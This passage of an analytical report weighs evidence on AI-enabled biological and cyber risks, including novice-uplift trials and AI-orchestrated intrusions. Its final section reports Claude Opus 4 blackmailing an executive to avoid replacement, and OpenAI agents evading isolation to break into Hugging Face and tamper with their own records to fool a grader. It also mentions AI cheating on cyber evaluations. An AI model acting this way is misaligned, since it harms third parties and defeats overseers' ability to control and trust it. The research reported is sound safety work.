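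Attackers also need a computer that can run the model. Epoch reported in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. A loner could therefore run a model about a year behind the frontier on his own computer. Amodei concedes that people can find ways around any model's safeguards, so the loner might get help sooner from a closed model, but he would risk the company noticing him.

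In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) thinks the attempt to limit strong cyber capabilities to trusted users is already over. He reads a June 2026 warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as a sign that the agencies agree. The figures support the milder conclusion that restrictions on closed models delay wide access by several months. The value of that delay depends on what defenders do with it.

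### Whether defenders can keep up

Defenders can use the same models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release whom the article also quotes, calls this overstated. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences.

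Software companies can send a fix to millions of machines at once, but it protects only the organisations that install it. Amodei thinks cyber defence has at least some hope of keeping pace with attack if people invest in it properly. He worries less about cyberattacks than about biological attacks for this reason, and because he thinks cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people.

He thinks attackers have a lasting advantage in biology. A disease spreads by itself, but people have to organise a defence by noticing the outbreak, developing a treatment and getting it to enormous numbers of people. Smith uses the same reasoning against the common reply that AI will design a vaccine in time. In his story, AI designs vaccines almost at once, but most people have already caught the viruses. During the COVID-19 pandemic, distributing vaccines took months even after countries knew how to make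 them.

The timing problem mainly affects defences that begin after the outbreak. Ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air, or stockpiles of good masks, could slow a disease that nobody has identified yet. Amodei recommends both, and either would also reduce the harm from natural pandemics. Bostrom describes a vulnerability as a period that begins when destruction becomes easy and ends when protection becomes affordable. To shorten that period, governments would have to pay for such defences before an attack, even though one may never happen.

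## Evidence on AI help with biological and chemical weapons

The misuse argument depends on AI supplying a skill that would-be attackers lack. Researchers call this help uplift, meaning how much more likely a person is to succeed at a harmful task with AI than with other available means, such as a search engine. Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they measure uplift indirectly. They give models exam questions, ask experts to try to extract dangerous advice, and watch beginners do harmless laboratory work. Forecasters estimate how likely an attack is, and AI companies look for suspicious requests from their customers. The main public studies are about biology, so we know much less about how much AI would help someone with a chemical weapon.

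### Exam questions for models

The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio introduced in 2025, has 322 questions about what to do when a virology experiment goes wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts answered parts of it and scored 22% on average. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of the experts on questions from their own specialties. By 2026 the newest models scored 55% to 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists.

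The test covers less than these scores suggest. It excludes explicitly hazardous material, so, as *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains, it measures relevant knowledge and not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. Beam's developer also dropped 172 of the 279 questions in its version because they require images. Laboratory work relies heavily on sight, and a text-only score doesn't show whether a model can help with the visual part of that work.

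Expert-level scores are no longer unusual. In *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), an open-weight coding model did about as well as human experts on the text questions, and the other open models compared did at least as well.

METR points out that companies can no longer use their models' below-expert scores on test questions to help rule out a serious risk. A model that fails the questions probably can't help much in a laboratory, but one that passes might still be of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask.

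*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. They worked for up to 13 hours on the longest set. Those with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets for which expert scores were available. Nearly 90% said they had little difficulty getting information that could be used for harm, despite the models' safeguards.

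But the models often did better alone than when novices used them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28%, about half of what the newest models score alone. Differences between the models may explain some of that gap, but Zhang concludes that the users were not making full use of the models' abilities. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

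### Experts looking for dangerous advice

In April 2026 several biosecurity experts told the New York Times about their red-teaming for AI companies, which involves trying to make a system misbehave so that its developer can correct it. They said widely available chatbots had given them detailed advice on turning pathogens into weapons, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, said one chatbot was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm.

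Relman and the companies could both be right. He knows enough to recognise good advice, but a beginner given the same answer might not be able to use it. Still, some of the advice concerned how to carry out an attack, which Aum Shinrikyo got wrong and most tests of models don't cover.

Red-teaming of this kind has no comparison group, so it doesn't show how far the same person would have got without AI. An early study from RAND, an American think tank, included a comparison group (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Teams planned biological attacks with or without a chatbot, and the researchers found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. The result is now mostly of historical interest because the models it used are several generations old.

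RAND's later work suggests the opposite. The Hindustan Times reports that in December 2025 two RAND scientists showed that commercially available models could help with the hardest stage of assembling a virus's genetic material. In the same month, the UK's AI Security Institute said that leading models could reliably write laboratory instructions for making viruses and bacteria. Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's centre on AI and security, says in the Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* that nobody knows exactly how fast these capabilities will advance, but that there is still time to build defences. The new results concern the quality of the models' instructions, and finding out whether beginners can follow them would require laboratory trials with beginners.

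### A trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a trial to measure how much AI models help novices in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally stop dangerous questions about biology. The other 76 could use the internet, but the researchers blocked their access to AI.

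The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial was harmless. The researchers registered in advance that their main question was how many people would complete the three core tasks. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

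Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, a result almost no one had expected. Chance could easily produce a difference that small.

| Share completing the three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Prediction by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
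| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Because so few people finished, the result is also imprecise. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed it. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing with AI, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the main result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

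To use more of the data, the researchers later fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimate that a novice with AI is about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as one without it. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, which means that, under the model, the true figure has a 95% probability of being in that range. The probability that AI helps at all is 85.5% under the same model. The researchers had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than their answer to the question they registered.

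Other results also suggest modest help. When the task was to keep cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group completed the step.

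The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks. A large effect on the typical task is unlikely, but a doubling remains possible. A real attack would be harder in some ways, because the trial left out finding materials and setting up a laboratory. It would be easier in other ways, because participants were not allowed to study at home or ask anyone for help, and had only eight weeks, whereas an attacker could take a year. METR says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

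The result also comes from models that developers have since replaced. METR says four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. It would like a new trial every six months, but the first one cost $1.9 million and took a team of four people more than a year. In November 2026, researchers were still describing a trial with stronger models as future work.

### Right answers and failed experiments

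A model can outscore virologists on an exam while a novice using it fails at lab work, partly because experts write the exam questions in technical language and include the relevant facts. A novice whose cells are dying has to notice that something is wrong, work out which details matter and describe them. The novice also may not realise when the model's answer is mistaken. Hong and colleagues think this may explain why AI seems to help trained researchers more than it helped their participants.

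The participants also may not have used the models well. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although one might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use might not have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Between weeks two and eight, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped.

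Bad advice mattered more than it first seemed. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). One task began with choosing components, which people could do at a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. Only 12 went on to complete the task, so most seemed to have failed for lack of manual skill.

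In fact, many of the 56 had ordered several components, including wrong ones. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used the wrong components in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method, which left 29 people with a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%. The rate would be 21% if all 56 had had a workable plan.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. This is reasonable, but the 41% may overstate the beginners' ability. Those who arrived at a sound plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory, and the others might have failed there even with the right components.

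### The sceptical biologists

Many biologists doubt that information was the main obstacle to making biological weapons. Michael Imperiale, a retired professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times that producing a virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping it works. When a delicate experiment fails, someone has to know what went wrong and how to fix it, which textbooks can't teach.

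Researchers call such unwritten skill tacit knowledge. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, explains that published instructions for most relevant techniques have existed for decades. Biologists learn by working beside someone experienced, much as plumbers and surgeons do. A student can need more than 50 attempts just to move small amounts of liquid accurately. If the difficulty lies in this hands-on work, a system that finds and explains instructions removes only a small part of it.

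A biological weapon also requires much more than virology. Olvera writes in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that an unskilled person is unlikely to complete every step, even with AI's help in planning, because most of the later steps are physical. Fewer than 8% of the participants in Active Site's trial completed even the basic workflow. States that developed biological weapons used teams with decades of experience.

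The trial is mixed evidence for the sceptics' case. Most participants failed, as the sceptics would expect, but more than half of the internet group kept cells growing, which experts had thought would be hard to learn without a mentor. Some of the failures that looked like clumsiness began with a wrong choice at the computer. Tacit knowledge is clearly an obstacle, but even specialists have trouble predicting which steps depend on it. The sceptics' argument is stronger for the whole chain of steps than for any one skill in it.

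They also provide less evidence about people who already know some biology. A trained scientist has much of the tacit knowledge that a novice lacks and can spot a foolish answer. METR notes that the trial did not test whether AI could help teams of experts design something new. Testing that would be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is difficult to define when nobody has done the work before.

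### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Nobody has observed an AI-assisted epidemic, so estimates of the overall risk rely on judgment. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic in 2028 with more than 100,000 deaths.

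The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if models reached several capabilities, including troubleshooting virology problems as well as a top team. If those yearly rates stayed constant, the risk over ten years would rise from about 3% to about 14%. The participants also considered protective measures, and the institute identified several that would reduce the added risk.

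Even at 1.5% a year, such an epidemic would happen only about once in 67 years, so we won't soon learn from events whether the experts were right. Their record on related questions is mixed. Most did not expect AI to outperform humans on the virology test until after 2030, according to an article that WISH Pittsburgh reposted, yet AI had already done so. The people who predicted the result of Active Site's trial erred in the other direction, expecting AI to help beginners far more than it did. METR says that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the trial.

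*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* instead starts with a measured capability and estimates the yearly risk. It supposes that AI enables an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would mean 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

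This estimate helps in judging how worrying a trial result would be. The interval for Active Site's main result extends to a gain of roughly ten percentage points. The trial's tasks were also easier than the one in the calculation, because its virus was simpler than influenza, as Olvera notes. A new trial in which AI raised the success rate by ten or fifteen points would be a much more serious warning.

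### What developers concluded

During 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards without waiting for the trial, because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons. The models now did better than experts on the tests, which removed the companies' best reason for thinking that a novice would fail, although the companies had not shown that a novice could succeed.

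This was a sensible response to uncertain evidence, despite the trial's result. METR argues that developers need months to build filters that catch dangerous requests without blocking ordinary science. If they waited until a trial found a large effect, the model would already be in use.

Anthropic had earlier said that it could not rule out the danger. By September 2026 it had concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 reaches CB-1, its threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for help with novel ones. CB-2 matters because defenders may have no vaccine, treatment or test ready for a novel weapon. Active Site's participants followed an established kind of procedure, so their results have little bearing on CB-2.

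In late 2026 the UK set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its two aims are to speed up medical research with AI and to make sure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon.

### Suspicious research by working scientists

Records of real use could show whether anyone is trying to make these weapons with AI, although each company sees only what its own customers do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases of possible biological misuse. McPhillips's CNN article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reports that the users had evaded the company's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. In 30 days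 of activity, Anthropic found about 35 separate research efforts that might be concerning. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that the company banned the accounts in the five cases.

The people in these cases were working scientists, and Anthropic could not tell whether they meant harm. One wanted help with a grant application for gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. Some researchers do such work to prepare for natural outbreaks. A scientist in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer its services might also hide his location just because he wants to use a good model. But a weapons programme could use the same explanations as cover.

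These cases are therefore weak evidence of attempted attacks, and they don't fit the story of a loner with no training. They fit better with the worry that AI could make capable people more capable, the possibility researchers have tested least. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* also observes that there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself.

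## Evidence on AI-enabled attacks on computer systems and infrastructure

AI companies have found only ambiguous signs that customers are working on biological weapons, but they have caught many people using AI to break into computers. The evidence on cyberattacks is therefore more direct. People who discuss it often run three claims together:

- AI helps people break into computer systems.
- AI can carry out most of a break-in by itself.
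- Such break-ins could cause a catastrophe.

There is good evidence that AI helps intruders, and since late 2025 there has been growing evidence that it can carry out most of an intrusion itself. There is much less evidence that such attacks could cause a catastrophe, because the known ones have mostly ended in stolen data or lost money.

### More work for fewer people

In the spring of 2026, one French-speaking activist used Anthropic's model Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. According to Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse, the activist went after 42 targets and broke into at least 14. The activist then built a site where anyone could search by name for people linked to a political movement. Anthropic thinks a campaign of this size would have needed many skilled people only a year earlier.

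The attackers in Anthropic's cases mostly used familiar methods, such as stolen passwords and deceptive emails, and no operation depended on a technique new to defenders. AI mainly supplied labour, as Brundage and colleagues had predicted in 2018.

The effect is harder to see in the overall amount of crime. Adevărul's *„Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești”*, a Romanian summary of a Financial Times article from November 2026, gives figures from the security company Orange Cyberdefense, which tracked about 1,500 cases of cyber extortion in 2020 and 7,100 in 2025. It found about 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026, a rate that would produce 10,000 over the whole year, about 40% more than in 2025. But the number had already been growing by an average of 36% a year, so these figures don't show that AI has sharply accelerated this crime. They also don't measure how much harm each case did.

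### Attacks that AI mostly ran

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them.

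Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, decided what to steal, and approved the main steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to attacking. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its human operator for two to ten minutes. But Claude's reports included passwords that didn't work and public information presented as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

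These details come from Anthropic, which did not name the victims and can see only how people use its own models. The security company Check Point included the campaign in a July 2026 report. The figures Hiru News quotes from that report match Anthropic's, so Check Point may have relied on Anthropic's account.

Companies that did not make the AI models involved have examined more of the evidence in a Mexican case. Check Point's *AI attacks are no longer experimental* credits the discovery to another company, Gambit Security, which recovered material from servers the attacker had used. Gambit found that between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026 a single operator broke into nine government agencies and reached tax records, patient files and electoral systems. The operator used commercial AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI for the core work. Dragos, an industrial security company, helped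 Gambit investigate one of the intrusions. Both companies studied the attacker's own records, but they worked together, and security companies have a commercial interest in publicising such threats.

The September 2026 report also describes a Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, that targeted about fifty organisations, including energy and healthcare companies and several government agencies. Two of the operators were undergraduates. The group's AI agents kept looking for software flaws and collecting information while the operators were away. The group stole students' personal data from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Anthropic, again the only source, does not report that the group interrupted anyone's electricity or medical care.

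Anthropic warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because a person directed every step in several of the most serious cases it reported. Attackers also kept the decisions that mattered most to them, such as whom to attack and how to make money from it. Orange Cyberdefense found no attack that AI had run from start to finish among its own incidents. All these campaigns had a human attacker, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without one.

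### Simulated attacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A successful attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, became the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

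A few weeks later, AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a second simulation focused on industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had failed Cooling Tower, but only because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so its failure showed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

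Neither simulation has anyone defending the network, and neither penalises a model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The result still matters because many real organisations have weak defences.

AISI also measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI can't say by how much, because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also limits how much text a model may process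 on each task, so its figures understate what a determined user could achieve.

A high score can overstate a model's skill. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. Evaluators therefore have to check how a model reached its answer before treating a success as evidence of skill.

In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or attack such systems in new ways when given only a broad goal. If Astra fits that description, AISI's doubts about well-defended networks may no longer apply to the newest models. But the designation is OpenAI's own judgement of the model's abilities, and it doesn't show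 that anyone has used Astra to cause harm in these ways.

### From stolen data to damaged machines

One victim of the Mexican campaign was a city's water and drainage utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how the attacker got into its office computers and then tried to reach its operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps. The attempt failed. Jay Deen of Dragos told Cybersecurity Dive that the AI recognised the industrial systems and planned ways to reach them without any prior specialist context.

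Causing physical damage is usually harder than stealing data. A thief only needs to copy files, which are much the same in every office. An attacker who wants to wreck a plant has to understand its particular machinery, and safety devices may shut the machinery down before it breaks. Staff can often run equipment by hand. A blackout also lasts only until engineers restore the power, while a thief keeps the stolen data.

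The Ukrainian blackout of December 2015 shows how much recovery matters. *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis* (2026) calls it the first documented case in which an attack on such control systems caused a large-scale blackout. About 225,000 customers lost power, but it was restored within about six hours, largely because workers switched it back on by hand at the substations.

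AI may reduce attackers' need for specialist knowledge. The security company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial systems and asked them to plan attacks in simulation. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the three best commercial models produced workable plans about 90% of the time, while the best open-weight model did so 36% of the time. Some plans left out critical steps or assumed access that the attacker didn't have. Frenos said its study did not show that AI could choose targets or carry out attacks without human direction.

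Attackers are trying to reach physical equipment, and some have succeeded. The same article mentions hackers in France who manipulated supermarket refrigeration systems to spoil food and start fires. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* reported attacks on American energy, water and agricultural companies. The harm in these cases has been far from catastrophic.

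The most expensive attacks have caused harm without damaging machinery. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and made their computers unusable. The damage is usually estimated at about $10 billion, mostly because businesses could not operate. An accident can have similar effects. Grey and Segerie describe a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that grounded flights, led hospitals to cancel operations and cost more than $5 billion. Both events were huge economic disasters, but neither caused mass death.

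### What a catastrophe would require

In *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, estimates that an attack would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week to cause $100 billion of damage. It estimates that this is roughly 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

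A rough calculation gives the same answer. In Ukraine, 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours, which is at most 1.35 million customer-hours. A hundred million people without power for a week would lose 16.8 billion person-hours, about 12,000 times as many. One customer may be a whole household, but the gap is too large for this to matter much.

GovAI considers two ways to cause such a blackout. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, or they could set off a cascade of failures and keep the grid from recovering. GovAI finds no single technical step that would stop attackers on either route. The main difficulty seems to be running the whole operation, so a government can't rely on watching for AI to supply one missing skill. Progress on long simulated attacks is also relevant, because those tests measure whether a model can keep a complicated operation going.

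Even a $100 billion blackout might kill thousands of people rather than millions. When a winter storm cut power to more than 4.5 million homes and businesses in Texas in February 2021, many for days, state officials counted 246 deaths. At a similar rate, a blackout affecting 100 million people would kill a few thousand. The two million deaths in the grid story depend on the power staying off for weeks in January.

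For a cyberattack to kill that many people, attackers would probably need to destroy equipment that takes months to replace, or undo repairs again and again. Hospitals and waterworks would have to run out of backup power, and help from other regions would have to fail. An attack might also lead to mass death indirectly, for instance if a government mistook it for the start of a war. These scenarios are possible, but evidence that AI can break into a network supports only their first step.

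The attackers most capable of such an operation also have reasons to hold back. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a scenario in which one of the world's leading cyber powers attacks a regional American electricity company, and tens of thousands of customers lose power for hours or days. In a second scenario, the attacker prepares to knock out a large part of the US grid and do billions of dollars of damage, but stops short of what would bring certain retaliation. Kevin Mandia, founder of the security company Mandiant, gives another reason in Axios' *The Big One* (2026). He expects a very large attack to hit a few targets or one industry, because it makes no sense to use up the best weapons on everything.

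AI could weaken that restraint by giving similar abilities to people who don't fear retaliation. It could also remove some human decisions from war. Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that autonomous cyberweapons built by armed forces create a credible route to catastrophe. NotPetya is a partial precedent, since it did much of its damage far from Ukraine. But no military is publicly known to have used the autonomous weapons they describe.

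Experts disagree about how much attention such scenarios deserve. According to Antena 3's *Atacurile cibernetice cu inteligență artificială au început deja*, Amodei warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take control of the whole internet within six to twelve months. Several security specialists, including Robert Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, think that talk of theoretical catastrophes distracts people from attacks that are already happening. Lee says the situation is less bad than people like to imagine, but worse than most of them realise. His company investigates real intrusions, so he is well placed to judge current attacks, but his experience is a weaker guide to AI systems much more capable than the ones attackers have used so far.

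### Attack, defence and growing investment

An AI system that finds software flaws can help attackers exploit them or defenders fix them. In the model of software flaws in Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), extra investment by both sides favours attackers when both start from a low level and defenders when both have reached a high one.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a program has ten serious flaws, and attackers and defenders each have the same chance, *p*, of finding any one of them. Attackers can use a flaw only if they find it and the defenders don't, which has a probability of *p*(1 − *p*). The chance that attackers have at least one usable flaw is then 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))¹⁰.

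| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that attackers have a usable flaw |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 9% |
| 10% | about 61% |
| 50% | about 94% |
| 90% | about 61% |
| 99% | about 9% |

Software is in the most danger when attackers and defenders are both moderately good at finding flaws. If both are poor at it, attackers rarely find anything, and if both are very good, defenders have usually found the same flaw. AI could therefore make software much less safe for some years, even if it eventually makes it safer than it is today.

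However, defenders must also fix the flaws they find. If both sides find 90% of the flaws but defenders fix only half of those in time, the attackers' chance rises from 61% to more than 99%. In August 2026, American researchers used OpenAI's and Google's models to find flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. Some of them had gone unnoticed for more than ten years. Adevărul also reports that US officials linked recent failures at Microsoft, in American air traffic and on an internal National Security Agency network to the rush to install software updates. A water utility with decades-old equipment may be even slower to install a fix, because it can't easily stop its pumps to test the fix.

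The model also leaves out attacks that don't depend on software flaws, such as a criminal persuading an employee to reveal a password. Defenders can't list every way to deceive people, and better software would help less against this kind of attack.

### A head start for defenders

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes giving defenders better access to AI than attackers have. In the simplified model, attackers have a 61% chance of success when both sides can find 10% of the flaws. That chance falls to about 10% if defenders can find and fix 90% while attackers still find 10%. A head start could therefore get defenders through the most dangerous period.

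Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations so that they could look for flaws in critical software. Digital Watch's *Anthropic expands AI cybersecurity programme for critical infrastructure* reports that Anthropic later planned to add about 150 more, in over 15 countries. In two weeks, AISI staff used several leading models to find and fix real problems in their own research platform, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. AISI employs security specialists, but a small utility may have nobody who can judge a model's findings or act on them.

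The head start is also short, since other models catch up within months. beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, published an open letter about a "limited window" for strengthening defences. Some of these companies sell the tools they want others to adopt, but their advice is reasonable even for people who doubt the worst scenarios. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* likewise urges every organisation that uses business software to strengthen its defences, ideally within months. The city utility in Mexico would have needed that advice, and someone to carry it out, before the attack.

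## Evidence on AI systems acting against instructions

In most of the cyberattacks described so far, a person wanted to break into a computer and AI made it easier. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone at OpenAI wanting them to, so that case doesn't fit the misuse framing. It may support the runaway-goal framing, but it fell far short of a catastrophe, so we need some idea of what smaller-scale evidence for that framing would look like.

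### Signs short of a catastrophe

A system with a runaway goal would probably show signs of it before it could do great harm. It would tend to pursue something nobody had asked for, and it would keep going when people or obstacles got in the way. It might hide what it was doing. Its actions would also have effects beyond the test or job its developers had given it.

None of these signs is conclusive. Developers train agents to be persistent because an agent that gave up at the first obstacle would be useless, and a badly secured test can let an agent reach outside computers without any effort. Concealment is more worrying, because a system that hides an action is distinguishing what its overseers would accept from what they wouldn't. How worrying it is also depends on whom the system is hiding the action from.

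According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether agents colluded, whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour. Without answers to the last two questions, investigators know only what a system did in one case.

### Blackmail at an invented company

Before 2026, much of the evidence came from laboratory experiments. In *Agentic Misalignment*, a June 2025 study, Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers access to an invented company's email. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was going to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs.

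Nobody had told the model to protect itself, so the result fits the instrumental convergence thesis. But Anthropic had designed the scenario so that blackmail was almost the only way to avoid replacement, and a model might recognise something so contrived as fiction. In a further test, Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This suggests the model wasn't just play-acting, although what a model writes about its beliefs isn't always reliable. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

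### The break-in at Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account of the July attack. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had records of about 1,300 agent runs, including each agent's chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts.

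The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw. The instructions ruled out other methods, but the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some of those with impossible tasks found a way to leave messages for one another. Soon about 1,200 agents were using an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

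METR concluded that most of the agents were trying to find out how the test would be scored. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 had expressed interest in the scoring program. The agents had worked out the answers to their tasks days earlier, but believed that a grader would read their records and reject any answer obtained the wrong way. OpenAI used no such grader, so they could have submitted the answers and received full marks without touching Hugging Face.

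The same mistaken belief explains much of the concealment. At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contain small, successful experiments with tampering. In the cases METR examined, the agents were trying to fool the automatic grader. METR found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people, such as harmless-sounding labels on malicious code submitted to Hugging Face.

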